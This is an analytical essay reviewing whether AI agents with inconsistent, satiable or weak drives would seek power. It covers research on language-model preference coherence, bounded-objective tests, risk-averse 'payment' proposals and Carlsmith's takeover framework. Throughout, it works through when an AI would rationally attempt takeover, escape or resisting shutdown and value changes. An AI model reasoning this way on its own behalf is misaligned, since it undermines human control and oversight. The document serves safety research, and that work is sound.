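An agent may have an inconsistency that nobody exploits. If the inconsistency costs the agent five dollars a year and finding it would cost five hundred dollars in computing time, the agent would do better to leave it alone. Omohundro expected rivals to search for such inconsistencies, but they have most reason to do so where they can trade often and for large sums. Pressure from rivals might therefore make an agent consistent about money while its other motives remain in conflict.

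Agents can also protect themselves without maximising expected utility. The driver could keep his circular preferences but refuse to return to any city he has already paid to leave. He would then stop losing money, although he still wouldn't have a consistent ranking of cities. Philosophers have proposed similar rules for agents with incomplete preferences.

Finally, knowing that an agent maximises expected utility doesn't by itself let us predict much about its behaviour. If utility can be assigned to whole histories, even the driver who goes round forever maximises a function that ranks going round highest. To predict that an agent will seek power, we need to know that its utility function concerns outcomes that power would help to bring about.

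People can be very capable and still have lasting inner conflicts. A successful surgeon may be torn between work and family for decades, and manage the conflict with schedules and promises without ever deciding exactly how much one is worth relative to the other. Ngo points out that people often want to systematize their morals but rarely their taste in food. One of his readers cited the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that basing all morality on harm is most prominent among educated Westerners. This suggests that people systematize partly because they learn to from their culture, not simply because they are intelligent.

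*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that points to the same conclusion. One group ranked AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. This is weak evidence, because a very intelligent agent's aims may be consistent but too complicated for an observer to recognise. The human example is also limited, because people can't easily edit their own motives, whereas Omohundro's argument concerns machines that can.

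### Consistent choices in language models

Researchers can use language models to test whether preferences become more consistent as systems become more capable. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models choices between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They asked about each pair repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a utility function that gave each outcome an average value and a spread to allow for variation between answers.

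Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in less than 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

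Greater consistency did not come with a stronger general preference for power. Mazeika and colleagues scored the outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. The models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, but it did not change with scale, and larger models were generally more opposed to coercive power. However, larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own values had changed, which resembles Bostrom's goal-content integrity. The models were choosing between descriptions, so these results don't show that they would resist such changes.

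The method also makes preferences look more complete than they may be. GPT-4o picked whichever option came first when choosing between a car and $3,000. It consistently preferred $10,000 to the car, and the car to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret picking the first option as expressing indifference, and averaging over the two orders records it as an even split. But incomplete preferences could produce the same pattern. Raising the $3,000 slightly, say to $3,001, would help distinguish indifference from incompleteness.

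In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made the choices more realistic by having 20 models carry out the tasks they picked. Again, more capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. They tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, and to avoid questions whose honest answers the user wouldn't like. They also favoured questions that invited the kind of text they wrote when free to write anything. A system can consistently have all of these tastes even if they serve no common purpose.

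### Changes of wording and context

Mazeika and colleagues found that the models' rankings stayed much the same when the questions were translated, reworded or placed after long software logs. Other studies make preferences look less stable. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in concrete versions of the same problems, some of which also changed the wording. It found substantial differences, as *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) notes in a review of this research. Wang and colleagues object that the concrete cases were still hypothetical, so the models faced no consequences from their choices.

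Models' choices seem to depend more on the task in which a question appears than on its exact wording. For *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. They asked some questions directly and placed others within a task, such as writing a news article, school essay, Reddit post or video blog script. In one experiment, the models compared countries on traits such as how interesting their culture is. For Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of comparisons, compared with 10 per cent for paraphrasing and 5 per cent for changing the randomness of the model's output.

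A second experiment used 50 outcomes like those of Mazeika and colleagues. The overall ranking hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks, but 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. Exchange rates between outcomes changed more. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Chance probably explains some of this gap, because the highest of five noisy estimates will always exceed the lowest. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, and for none when writing a news article.

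Harsanyi's weighted sum requires constant exchange rates, so these results count against a single set of weights that governs every task and fit context-bound drives better. However, Trhlik and colleagues didn't test whether the models' own preferences changed or only their guesses about what the user wanted written. A ghostwriter for two politicians may express different values in each speech while her own values stay the same. The most capable of the five models was the most sensitive to context, and the smallest was the least. This is the opposite of what we would expect if capability merged drives, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

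In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested models' consistency by strengthening or weakening whatever made an outcome desirable. They created a hundred "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from least to most desirable, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes. A consistent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative. On average, only 59.5 per cent of the sequences passed. The table gives the percentages for six models with and without reasoning before answering.

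| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |

The largest GPT-5.4 model was less consistent than the medium-sized one, and reasoning improved consistency in five of the six models. The test is strict because one small dip in seven steps fails a sequence, and most sequences rose overall. It can also be too lenient, because a model passes if it chooses every version equally often. This may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, whose choices changed little from one step to the next.

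These results don't necessarily conflict with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Three outcomes chosen at random from 500 will often differ greatly in value, so even a rough ranking will usually put them in a consistent order. The ladders test finer distinctions, where small inconsistencies are easier to detect. Large models therefore seem to have a stable broad ranking, but much less stable preferences between outcomes of similar value.

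### Whether a ranking guides behaviour

A system with a goal should work towards the outcomes it prefers as well as rank them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They fitted a ranking of outcomes to each model's choices, and these rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. Each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won. Other models judged the results without seeing the promises.

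When a model worked for an outcome it ranked highly, its work won 51.2 per cent of comparisons with work it did for an outcome it ranked low, which is no better than chance. The models were capable of better work, because when they were told to make a special effort, their work won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work done under ordinary instructions. They also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful. Some expected consequences can therefore affect how well a model works, but the models' rankings didn't predict the quality of their work. A model might still use its ranking when choosing between actions, which this experiment didn't test.

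Consistent choice is poor evidence of a single goal. Many drives with fixed weights can produce a perfectly consistent ranking of outcomes, and a system can have such a ranking without working any harder to achieve the outcomes it ranks highest. Evidence of a single goal would have to show that the system trades its drives off against each other at the same rates across different tasks, and that these rates guide its behavior over a long period.

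### Random errors

Hägele and colleagues took a different approach and examined models' mistakes. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its error is systematic, which statisticians call bias. If its answers vary from one attempt to the next, part of its error is random, and this part is called variance. The researchers gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and measured incoherence as the share of total error due to variance:

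incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, all from 2025, on science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on tasks where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The difficulty of those tasks does not fully explain this, because among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were more incoherent, although about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

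Because incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a total error of 0.40, with 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, so its incoherence is 25 per cent. If a larger model has 0.04 from bias and 0.06 from variance, its incoherence is 60 per cent, but its answers vary less and its total error is only 0.10. Averaging several attempts reduces the variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

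Random error doesn't show that a system has many drives. An assistant whose only goal is to answer letters may still sometimes click the wrong button. An assistant with several drives may make no random errors, for example if it always favours thrift after an invoice and promptness after a complaint.

One of Hägele and colleagues' own experiments supports this distinction. They trained networks of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The procedure had only one objective, but random error made up a larger share of the total error as the networks grew. Their systematic error fell faster than their random error because they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

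Systematic error is no better as a sign of a single goal, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question may simply have learned a false fact. If a model has separate drives, its choices should change predictably with the situation. The five models that Trhlik and colleagues studied showed this kind of pattern. In the comparisons of countries, all five became more favourable to poorer countries when writing a video script and more favourable to richer ones when answering without a task.

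## Whether drives that can be satisfied still call for unlimited resources

An agent whose drives can all be satisfied seems to have no reason to acquire unlimited resources, even if those drives merge into one. The office assistant that wants only ten reams of paper has no obvious reason to buy or seize a paper mill. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, summarise an argument for designing AI systems with such drives. Goals with an ideal range, such as maintaining body temperature, lower the stakes of each objective and weaken the incentive for extreme behaviour, because too much is as bad as too little.

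The usual objection is that an agent can always make its satisfaction more certain or longer-lasting. Bostrom imagines an AI that wants to make exactly a million paperclips. Once it has made them, it can't be completely sure it counted correctly, so it can go on using resources to check. The assistant could similarly worry that the cupboard will flood or that the ten reams will run out by Friday. More resources would help with both, even though an eleventh ream has no value in itself.

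### Bounded utility, satisficing and drives that return

How far an agent will go for extra certainty depends on what makes it satiable. An agent with a bounded utility function has a ceiling on its utility but still maximises expected utility. If the assistant assigns a utility of 1 to having at least ten reams and 0 to having fewer, its expected utility is the probability of having at least ten. It therefore prefers a probability of 99.9 per cent to one of 99 per cent, and 99.99 per cent to either. The same reasoning applies to Bostrom's paperclip counter.

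A drive is satiable only if its utility function becomes flat at some finite level. A bounded utility function need not do this. For example, if x paperclips are worth x/(x + 1), utility never reaches 1, but every further paperclip still adds a little.

A satisficing rule, by contrast, accepts any option that is good enough. If the assistant's threshold is a 99 per cent chance of having ten reams, the assistant has no reason to prefer a 99.9 per cent chance. A drive like hunger differs from both because it can be fully satisfied today and return tomorrow, so an agent with such a drive needs a continuing supply.

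Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that a satisficer isn't safe, even though it stops caring about certainty at its threshold. His satisficer aims for an expected total of nine paperclips, so it is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having made ten. But if it can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may be an easy way to reach its target. A maximiser with the same goal will do at least as well on average as a satisficer, unless others penalise it for being a maximiser.

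Readers replied that remaining a satisficer might also be good enough, so the agent would have no reason to change. One of them then described a situation that would give it a reason. Sally, a satisficer whose target is nine paperclips, enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would refuse the nine and get ten, which raises her expected total to (8 + 10)/2 = 9. That meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

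Sally could also reach her target by resolving in advance to refuse the first prize, which is a much smaller change than becoming a maximiser. Armstrong's argument therefore establishes less than his title suggests. A satisficer can acceptably become a maximiser, but it has to act like one only when its target is hard to reach. When the target is easy, its behaviour depends on how it chooses among acceptable options, which the satisficing rule does not specify. If it chooses at random, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies. It might also build a machine that maximises paperclips and fail to switch the machine off after the ninth paperclip.

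Attempts to repair the rule create other problems. A satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips that looks only at the expected total would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected total is ten. We can rule this out by giving no value to paperclips beyond the ninth, but the agent is then a maximiser with a bounded utility function and again has a reason to seek extra certainty. Armstrong also considered requiring that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold in future. He concluded that the agent would blind itself or turn itself off once it reached the threshold, so that no bad news could lower its estimate.

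### The price of certainty

A bounded maximiser always values more certainty, but the value of each further step shrinks quickly. Suppose that the assistant needs one delivery of paper tomorrow. Each supplier fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and one successful delivery is enough. With n suppliers, the chance that they all fail is 0.1ⁿ, so the nth supplier raises the chance of success by

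0.1ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1ⁿ = 0.9 × 0.1ⁿ⁻¹

The first supplier adds 0.9 of the full value of having paper, the second 0.09, the third 0.009 and the fourth 0.0009. If arranging each supplier costs 0.001 of that value, the assistant stops at three, because the fourth would cost more than it adds. If the cost falls to a billionth, it stops at nine. Each tenfold fall in cost adds one supplier, so the number of suppliers grows only logarithmically as they get cheaper. Making them a million times cheaper triples the number, while total spending falls from three thousandths of the value of having paper to nine billionths.

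The calculation makes Bostrom's example less alarming for any agent that has something else to do with its resources. But using up a resource matters to an agent only if doing so reduces something the agent wants. If the assistant wants nothing except paper, it has no other use for money and staff time, so it may spend everything it has on tiny gains in certainty. If it also wants to keep spending down and avoid disturbing the staff, those drives give it a reason not to add another supplier. An agent with several satiable drives may therefore stop much sooner than an agent with one.

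### Shared failures, rivals and endless needs

The result also depends on suppliers failing independently. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a flood that stops every delivery. The assistant's chance of getting paper then can't exceed 99 per cent, however many suppliers it has, and at the higher price it still stops at three. But protection against the flood is worth almost 0.01, about ten times the price of a supplier. Shared risks therefore give the assistant less reason to buy more of the same thing and more reason to control whatever could make everything fail at once. For an AI system, being switched off could be such a risk if nobody else would finish its work.

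Rivals can increase demand much further because they respond to what the agent does. If a competitor can block any three suppliers, the assistant needs six to be as secure as it was with three. If the competitor can block another supplier whenever the assistant adds one, no number is enough, and the assistant has to outspend the competitor, disable it or make a deal. But acquiring power can create rivals. One of Armstrong's readers suggested that a satisficer might make only modest demands, since trying to take over the world would provoke opposition that might defeat it.

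The assistant may also need paper every day. Suppose that the suppliers' failures are independent from day to day and that one missed delivery ruins everything permanently. Three suppliers give it a 99.9 per cent chance of getting through any one day, but only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand. Over an endless future, any fixed number of suppliers will eventually all fail on the same day. If the assistant starts with one and adds another every day, it has about an 89 per cent chance of never missing a delivery. It could add them more slowly and still have some chance of lasting for ever, but it could never stop adding them.

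An agent can therefore need unlimited resources to satisfy a drive forever, even if a finite amount satisfies it each day. Discounting future days restores a limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of successful days is worth ten times as much as one day. If each supplier has a one-time cost of 0.001 of a day's value, the assistant stops adding suppliers at five.

### Hunger and homeostasis

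Hunger and thirst are familiar examples of drives that return. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, model how an animal could learn to satisfy them. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps variables such as temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. In the model, each variable hᵢ has a setpoint hᵢ*, its ideal level, and the animal's overall drive D measures how far its internal state H is from the setpoints:

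D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how steeply the drive rises as the animal moves away from its setpoints. The reward for an outcome that changes the internal state by K is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal is three units short of water and lacks nothing else. If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is the square of the shortage, so it starts at 9. The first unit of water reduces it to 4, for a reward of 5. The second and third units bring rewards of 3 and 1. A fourth takes the animal past its setpoint, for a reward of −1. The animal therefore has a reason to stop drinking, whereas the assistant merely gains nothing from an eleventh ream.

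Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal which maximises its discounted rewards also keeps its discounted drive as low as possible. In a version with separate time steps, the rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where γ is the discount factor and D₀ is the drive at the start. The animal can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by making the later terms small. Without discounting, each reduction in the drive cancels against a later increase, and only the first and last states matter. An animal could then let itself become dangerously thirsty and lose no reward overall, provided it drank enough at the end. Discounting makes it return to the setpoint quickly and stay there.

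The model also explains how animals prepare for a disturbance before it happens. Every day for eight days, experimenters gave animals a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day they gave only the signal, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because their bodies had begun to compensate in advance. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn to act in advance, for example by pressing a lever for warmth when a signal indicates that cold is coming.

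An animal that prepares for needs it doesn't yet have is doing something like acquiring resources. The setpoint limits how much water it drinks but not how many wells it controls, because it can control a second well without drinking more. Simulated animals in the model also prefer a steady supply to a risky one with the same average, because rare large shortages are worse than frequent small ones. This gives them a reason to keep reserves. To limit accumulation directly, a designer would have to put the setpoint on the reserves, so that the assistant would treat twenty reams of paper in the cupboard as too many.

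The limit also depends on the agent correctly judging how much a resource will satisfy its drive. In the model, an animal estimates the value of food from its taste, before digesting it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals seek saccharin, which tastes good but contains no calories. A drive with a definite setpoint could still lead to excess if the agent relied on a misleading signal.

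### Language models with bounded objectives

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep to bounded objectives over many steps. They ran two models in simple text simulations, with ten trials of 100 steps for each task. In one task, the model had to keep an internal measure near a target by choosing how many potatoes to eat, while random changes pushed the measure up or down. Potatoes were unlimited, but eating too many lowered the reward, and the model saw its rewards at every step.

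Both models mostly succeeded with one measure. With two independent measures, they often began well but then started to consume far too much for one of them. One model increased its consumption at every step. Sometimes a model also stopped correcting the other measure. Once a model began to fail, it usually didn't recover, even though its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, was far from full.

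Another task had no upper target. The model could collect up to ten units at each step, divided between two goods. Each further unit of a good earned less than the one before, so balancing the two would have earned the most, but the models often collected only one of the goods. They did much better when told that balance was beneficial, though some trials still failed. In a third task, where the potatoes regrew more slowly if the model harvested too many, one model was moderately greedy and the other harvested too few.

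Pihlakas and colleagues think the models may be biased towards maximising a single objective without limit. They also suggest that a model may increasingly copy patterns in its own recent actions. A model that has just consumed five, six and seven units might consume eight next to continue the sequence, regardless of its target. It is unclear why this would happen mainly with two objectives.

Neither explanation supports Bostrom's argument about certainty. His agent gathers extra resources because they make success more likely, whereas these models reduced their own rewards without making success more likely. The experiments show that a bounded objective in the instructions doesn't guarantee bounded behaviour. They are limited evidence about current systems, since the researchers did most of the work in early 2025. Researchers could test the copying explanation by showing a model its current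 measures and rewards at each step but hiding its previous actions. If it still consumed more and more, it couldn't be copying itself.

### AI systems that prefer a safe payment

Some researchers want to use satiation or risk aversion to make AI systems safer. An early version of the idea appears in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. She describes a young AI that thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape. If it fails, people will shut it down. It can instead cooperate and receive a modest reward.

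Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops the proposal in detail. Forethought, a research organisation, suggests training AI systems so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last, with a utility function such as

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is wealth in dollars. Suppose that such a system has undesirable goals and a 50 per cent chance of taking over the world, and will end up with nothing if it fails. If it thinks there is a 51 per cent chance that people will keep a promise to pay it, an offer of about $394 is enough to make it cooperate. That sum has a utility of about 0.98, and 51 per cent of 0.98 is slightly more than 50 per cent of 1. At the same odds, a system that valued resources in direct proportion to their quantity would want an offer of about 98 per cent of the universe, since 0.50/0.51 is about 0.98.

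This function is bounded but not satiable, so the system always prefers more money. Forethought accepts that a system with no interest in resources might be better, but doubts that developers can train one, because many training tasks reward acquiring resources. The proposal makes a reliable payment more attractive than an uncertain chance at a large prize. A system certain to receive $800 if it cooperates has a utility of about 0.9997, so it will rebel only if its chance of success exceeds 99.97 per cent. The protection fails once a system is more confident that it can take over than that people will pay it. Forethought recommends using earlier, weaker systems to prepare for that stage.

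A system can also be so risk-averse that it might steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success rather than cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394. Another objection is that a payment may not be a safe option for a system that cares about something in the wider world, such as the number of paperclips. Taking over would give it more control over that number and so reduce the uncertainty it dislikes. Forethought calculates that slightly higher pay would outweigh this advantage.

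It is also uncertain whether training with small sums would affect choices with enormous stakes. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that the preferences are stable once the system has acquired them, because they satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and so give it no inconsistency to correct. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* tested whether Qwen3-8B, a small language model, could acquire them from training on small gambles. Before training, the model chose the cooperative option in 2.45 per cent of hypothetical cases with astronomical stakes. The best training methods raised this to about two thirds, but the model still chose to rebel in about a third of cases.

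Newer models are mostly becoming less risk-averse without such training. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.57 tokens and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. They found that many recent models calculate the expected amount, whatever the good. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. The researchers warn that answers about lotteries may not predict how models act as agents. Still, the results give little reason to expect models to treat resources as satiable unless developers train them to.

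Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends satisfying AI systems' preferences when this takes few resources, as long as developers don't catch the systems undermining human control. For example, if a system seeks high scores, developers could give it a nearly perfect score for every task and a small bonus for good work. It compares such preferences to hunger, which good people feel too, but which would lead almost anyone to steal if they had no other way to eat.

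Developers would find out how much is enough by looking for a payment that the system values as much as a 99 per cent chance of the best cheap reward it could have. If all its unwanted preferences are cheap to satisfy and it is 90 per cent sure that developers will keep paying, it should rebel only if its chance of success is above about 89 per cent. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.6 mostly denied having preferences of its own. It rejected both options in one of two attempts and reluctantly chose a donation to charity in the other. If a system's preferences are indeterminate, there may be no fact about which payment would satisfy it.

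Satisfying some drives can also make the others more influential. Redwood Research gives the example of a system whose motives are 90 per cent satisfiable with few resources and 10 per cent ambitious and dangerous. Once developers have satisfied the first group, the ambitious motives may direct most of what the system does, although it will still want to avoid being caught and losing its payments. *Can the AI be satisfied* objects more generally that if even one of an AI system's preferences has no limit, satisfying the rest won't make it content. A person, for example, can get enough oxygen but may never stop wanting to improve the world.

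The objection is right that the system could use more resources, but it doesn't establish how many the system would try to get. A weak but unlimited desire for paperclips gives the assistant some reason to want a paperclip factory. It will try to get one only if that desire outweighs its reasons to limit spending and avoid disturbing the staff.

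## Whether weak or short-lived motives justify the cost of gaining power

The office assistant's other drives can outweigh its weak desire for a paperclip factory, but this does not show that every agent with weak motives is safe. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number changes none of its choices, because the option that scored highest before still does. A machine that wanted only paperclips would therefore behave the same way whether it wanted them faintly or desperately.

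A motive can be weak only relative to rival motives, the drawbacks of acting on it, or a tendency to do nothing. Suppose an assistant does nothing unless some option promises an improvement of at least 1. It could then stop acting if all its utilities were divided by a thousand but the threshold stayed at 1. Scale also affects an agent that chooses partly at random. In LawrenceC's toy model, reducing the strengths of two shards from 2 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.1 lowers the agent's chance of following the stronger one from 73 to about 52 per cent.

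### Cost, risk and delay

An agent that maximises expected utility will seek power when

p × γᵗ × G > C + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and G is how much better off the agent would be with the power than without it. The gain arrives after t steps, and γ is the discount factor. C is the loss from trying, whether or not the attempt succeeds, and L is the further loss if it fails. Doubling G, C and L together doesn't change whether the attempt is worthwhile.

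Suppose the assistant could try to take control of the firm's budget. It has a 0.6 chance of succeeding, and success would be worth 100. Trying would lose it 10, and failing would lose it another 50 because the firm would restrict what it can do. The right-hand side is 10 + 0.4 × 50 = 30. If the gain came at once, the left-hand side would be 60, and the assistant would try. If the gain came after 500 steps, the decision would depend on how patient the assistant is. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain keeps only 0.7 per cent of its value, so the left-hand side falls to about 0.4 and the assistant would not try. With a discount factor of 0.999, the gain keeps 61 per cent of its value, so the left-hand side is about 36 and the assistant would still try. The less patient assistant would try only if control of the budget were worth at least about 7,600.

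Patience matters even more if power brings a steady benefit. A benefit of 1 at every step from step 500 onwards has a present value of about 0.66 if the discount factor is 0.99 and about 606, over nine hundred times as much, if it is 0.999.

*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) suggests shortening AI systems' planning horizons, at least in the near term, to reduce their need for resources and self-preservation. The calculation supports this, but discounting matters less when an agent can gain power quickly. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that needs only 50 steps to gain power keeps about 60 per cent of the payoff. A horizon short enough for today's systems may therefore be too long for faster ones. People also want systems that can plan over months.

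Some goals are to do something quickly, so taking time to gain power works against them. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to hoard resources or improve its own mind would only delay the delivery.

### When weak drives add up

Unlike most means, power can serve many drives at once, so making each drive weak does not protect against a takeover if power serves enough of them. Suppose that controlling the budget would give twenty of the assistant's drives a gain of 0.5 each and two others a loss of 4 each. None of the twenty could justify the takeover alone, but their combined gain of 10 outweighs the loss of 8. With only fifteen such drives, the gain would be 7.5 and the assistant would leave the budget alone.

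If the two opposing drives stood to lose 6 each, the same twenty gains would no longer outweigh the losses. Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, suggests that more capable agents often have more varied goals, and that an AI system's goals might include deferring to people, avoiding violent conflict and respecting procedures. He admits that this is speculation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, similarly argues that we can't expect an agent to pursue survival without assuming something about its final goals and how much weight each has.

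This arithmetic counts every drive at the moment of decision. If the assistant's drives are context-bound, only the active ones count. Suppose just one of the 22 drives is active at a time. Whenever it is one of the 20 that gain, the assistant expects a gain of 0.5 and no loss, so it goes ahead, whether the two opposing drives stand to lose 6 each or 600. For example, after an invoice arrives, thrift might lead the assistant to route all purchasing through itself while its wish to leave the staff in peace is dormant.

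A long project is much harder for such an agent. Suppose that taking over the budget requires many steps, that each of the 22 drives is equally likely to be active at each step, and that the assistant abandons the project if one of the two opposing drives becomes active. It has a 91 per cent chance of getting through one step, a 39 per cent chance of getting through ten, and less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through fifty. These figures may be too high, because they assume that the other twenty drives always support the project, even though a drive may be dormant again by the time the benefit arrives. Short-lived motives are therefore a better safeguard against long campaigns than against a single easy step that nobody can reverse.

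### Carlsmith's framework

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats the ability to see a plan through as a separate requirement for seeking power. People often lack this ability, as when someone resolves to go to the gym every day and then doesn't. Carlsmith writes mainly about attempts to take over the world, but he also intends the framework to cover milder cases, such as interfering with shutdown.

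He also requires that the AI system can plan, that planning drives its behaviour in this case, and that its search for plans includes ways of taking over. At least some of its motives must concern outcomes far enough ahead for the takeover to succeed and the power to be useful. If the system has to fetch coffee within five minutes, a takeover that takes longer than that won't help.

If a system meets these requirements, five factors determine whether it is rational for it to attempt a takeover:

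- Satisfaction without takeover: how much it values the best option that doesn't involve taking over.
- Ambition: how much it values the world it would control if it succeeded.
- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying or killing.
- Chance of success: how likely it thinks its best takeover plan is to work.
- Aversion to failure: how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails.

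Carlsmith imagines someone who cares only about spending the next week with family and making a single paperclip. This person could take over the world in order to check the paperclip again and again, but that would mean leaving home for a month of hacking and building. Suppose that staying at home leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance that the paperclip doesn't exist. Taking over can then add at most a thousandth of the paperclip's value, so it is worth missing the week with family only if the paperclip matters more than a thousand times as much. Even someone with no family has reason to stay at home if the attempt carries a 1 per cent chance that the paperclip will be destroyed, because that risk is ten times as large as the one the attempt was meant to remove.

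According to Carlsmith, the classic argument that AI systems will try to take over relies heavily on the assumption that some of them could do so very easily and in many ways. If success is almost certain, aversion to failure hardly matters. If there are many routes, a system that objects to lying can find one that doesn't involve anything it counts as a lie. Without this assumption, we need to know much more about a system's motives and about what kind of takeover is available. Someone who would gladly accept a flourishing kingdom may not want it if they could conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons.

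Carlsmith considers the time horizon another weak point in the classic argument. Developers may train systems to make money over the next year, but this is a reason to expect motives that extend about a year ahead, not concern for the entire future.

One reader of Carlsmith's post expected misaligned systems to place almost no value on their best option without takeover, because their values would have almost nothing in common with ours. If so, even a little ambition could be enough to justify a takeover, just as a faint desire for paperclips would be enough for a machine with no other desires.

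Another reader argued that takeover can be unattractive even when it is easy, because a system that strong could get most of what it wants through trade and compromise. Suppose a system has a 90 per cent chance of winning a war for all the world's resources, and the war would cost each side 5 per cent of them. Fighting is then worth 85 per cent to the system and 5 per cent to everyone else, so both sides would do better with a deal that gives the system 90 per cent. This is a good argument against expecting war, provided both sides can trust the deal. It doesn't count against the pursuit claim, because a system that bargains its way to 90 per cent of the world's resources has still sought power. A third reader objected that people should also fear lawful takeovers, such as those achieved through propaganda.

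### Weak desires and falling costs

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne use the instrumental convergence thesis to argue that AI systems might destroy humanity. Svarc objects that the thesis doesn't specify how strongly agents will pursue power or what they will give up for it. A father, for example, needs some power and resources to care for his children, but gaining more isn't always in his interests. Svarc thinks the argument needs a much stronger claim, that for a wide range of goals, a system's best chance of getting what it wants overall is to pursue power even if this destroys humanity.

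Cappelen and colleagues agree that a system may not want power strongly enough to seek human extinction, but they reply that its circumstances could make even a modest desire dangerous. If people constantly destroy and replace AI systems, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals, the systems will have little to lose. Deterrence may also fail, since it works best between parties of comparable strength. In the inequality above, harsh treatment raises G by making life without power worse, and weak deterrence lowers L. The system could then seek power even though its final goals are no stronger than before.

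They also point out that they never claimed catastrophe was nearly certain. They multiply three chances: that a system seeks power and self-preservation at some point, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. If these were 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the result would be 3 per cent, and their argument requires only a few per cent. They are also considering thousands of years, over which a motive that is rarely strong enough may still be strong enough once. An event with a 0.1 per cent chance each year, independently of other years, has a 63 per cent chance of happening within a thousand years.

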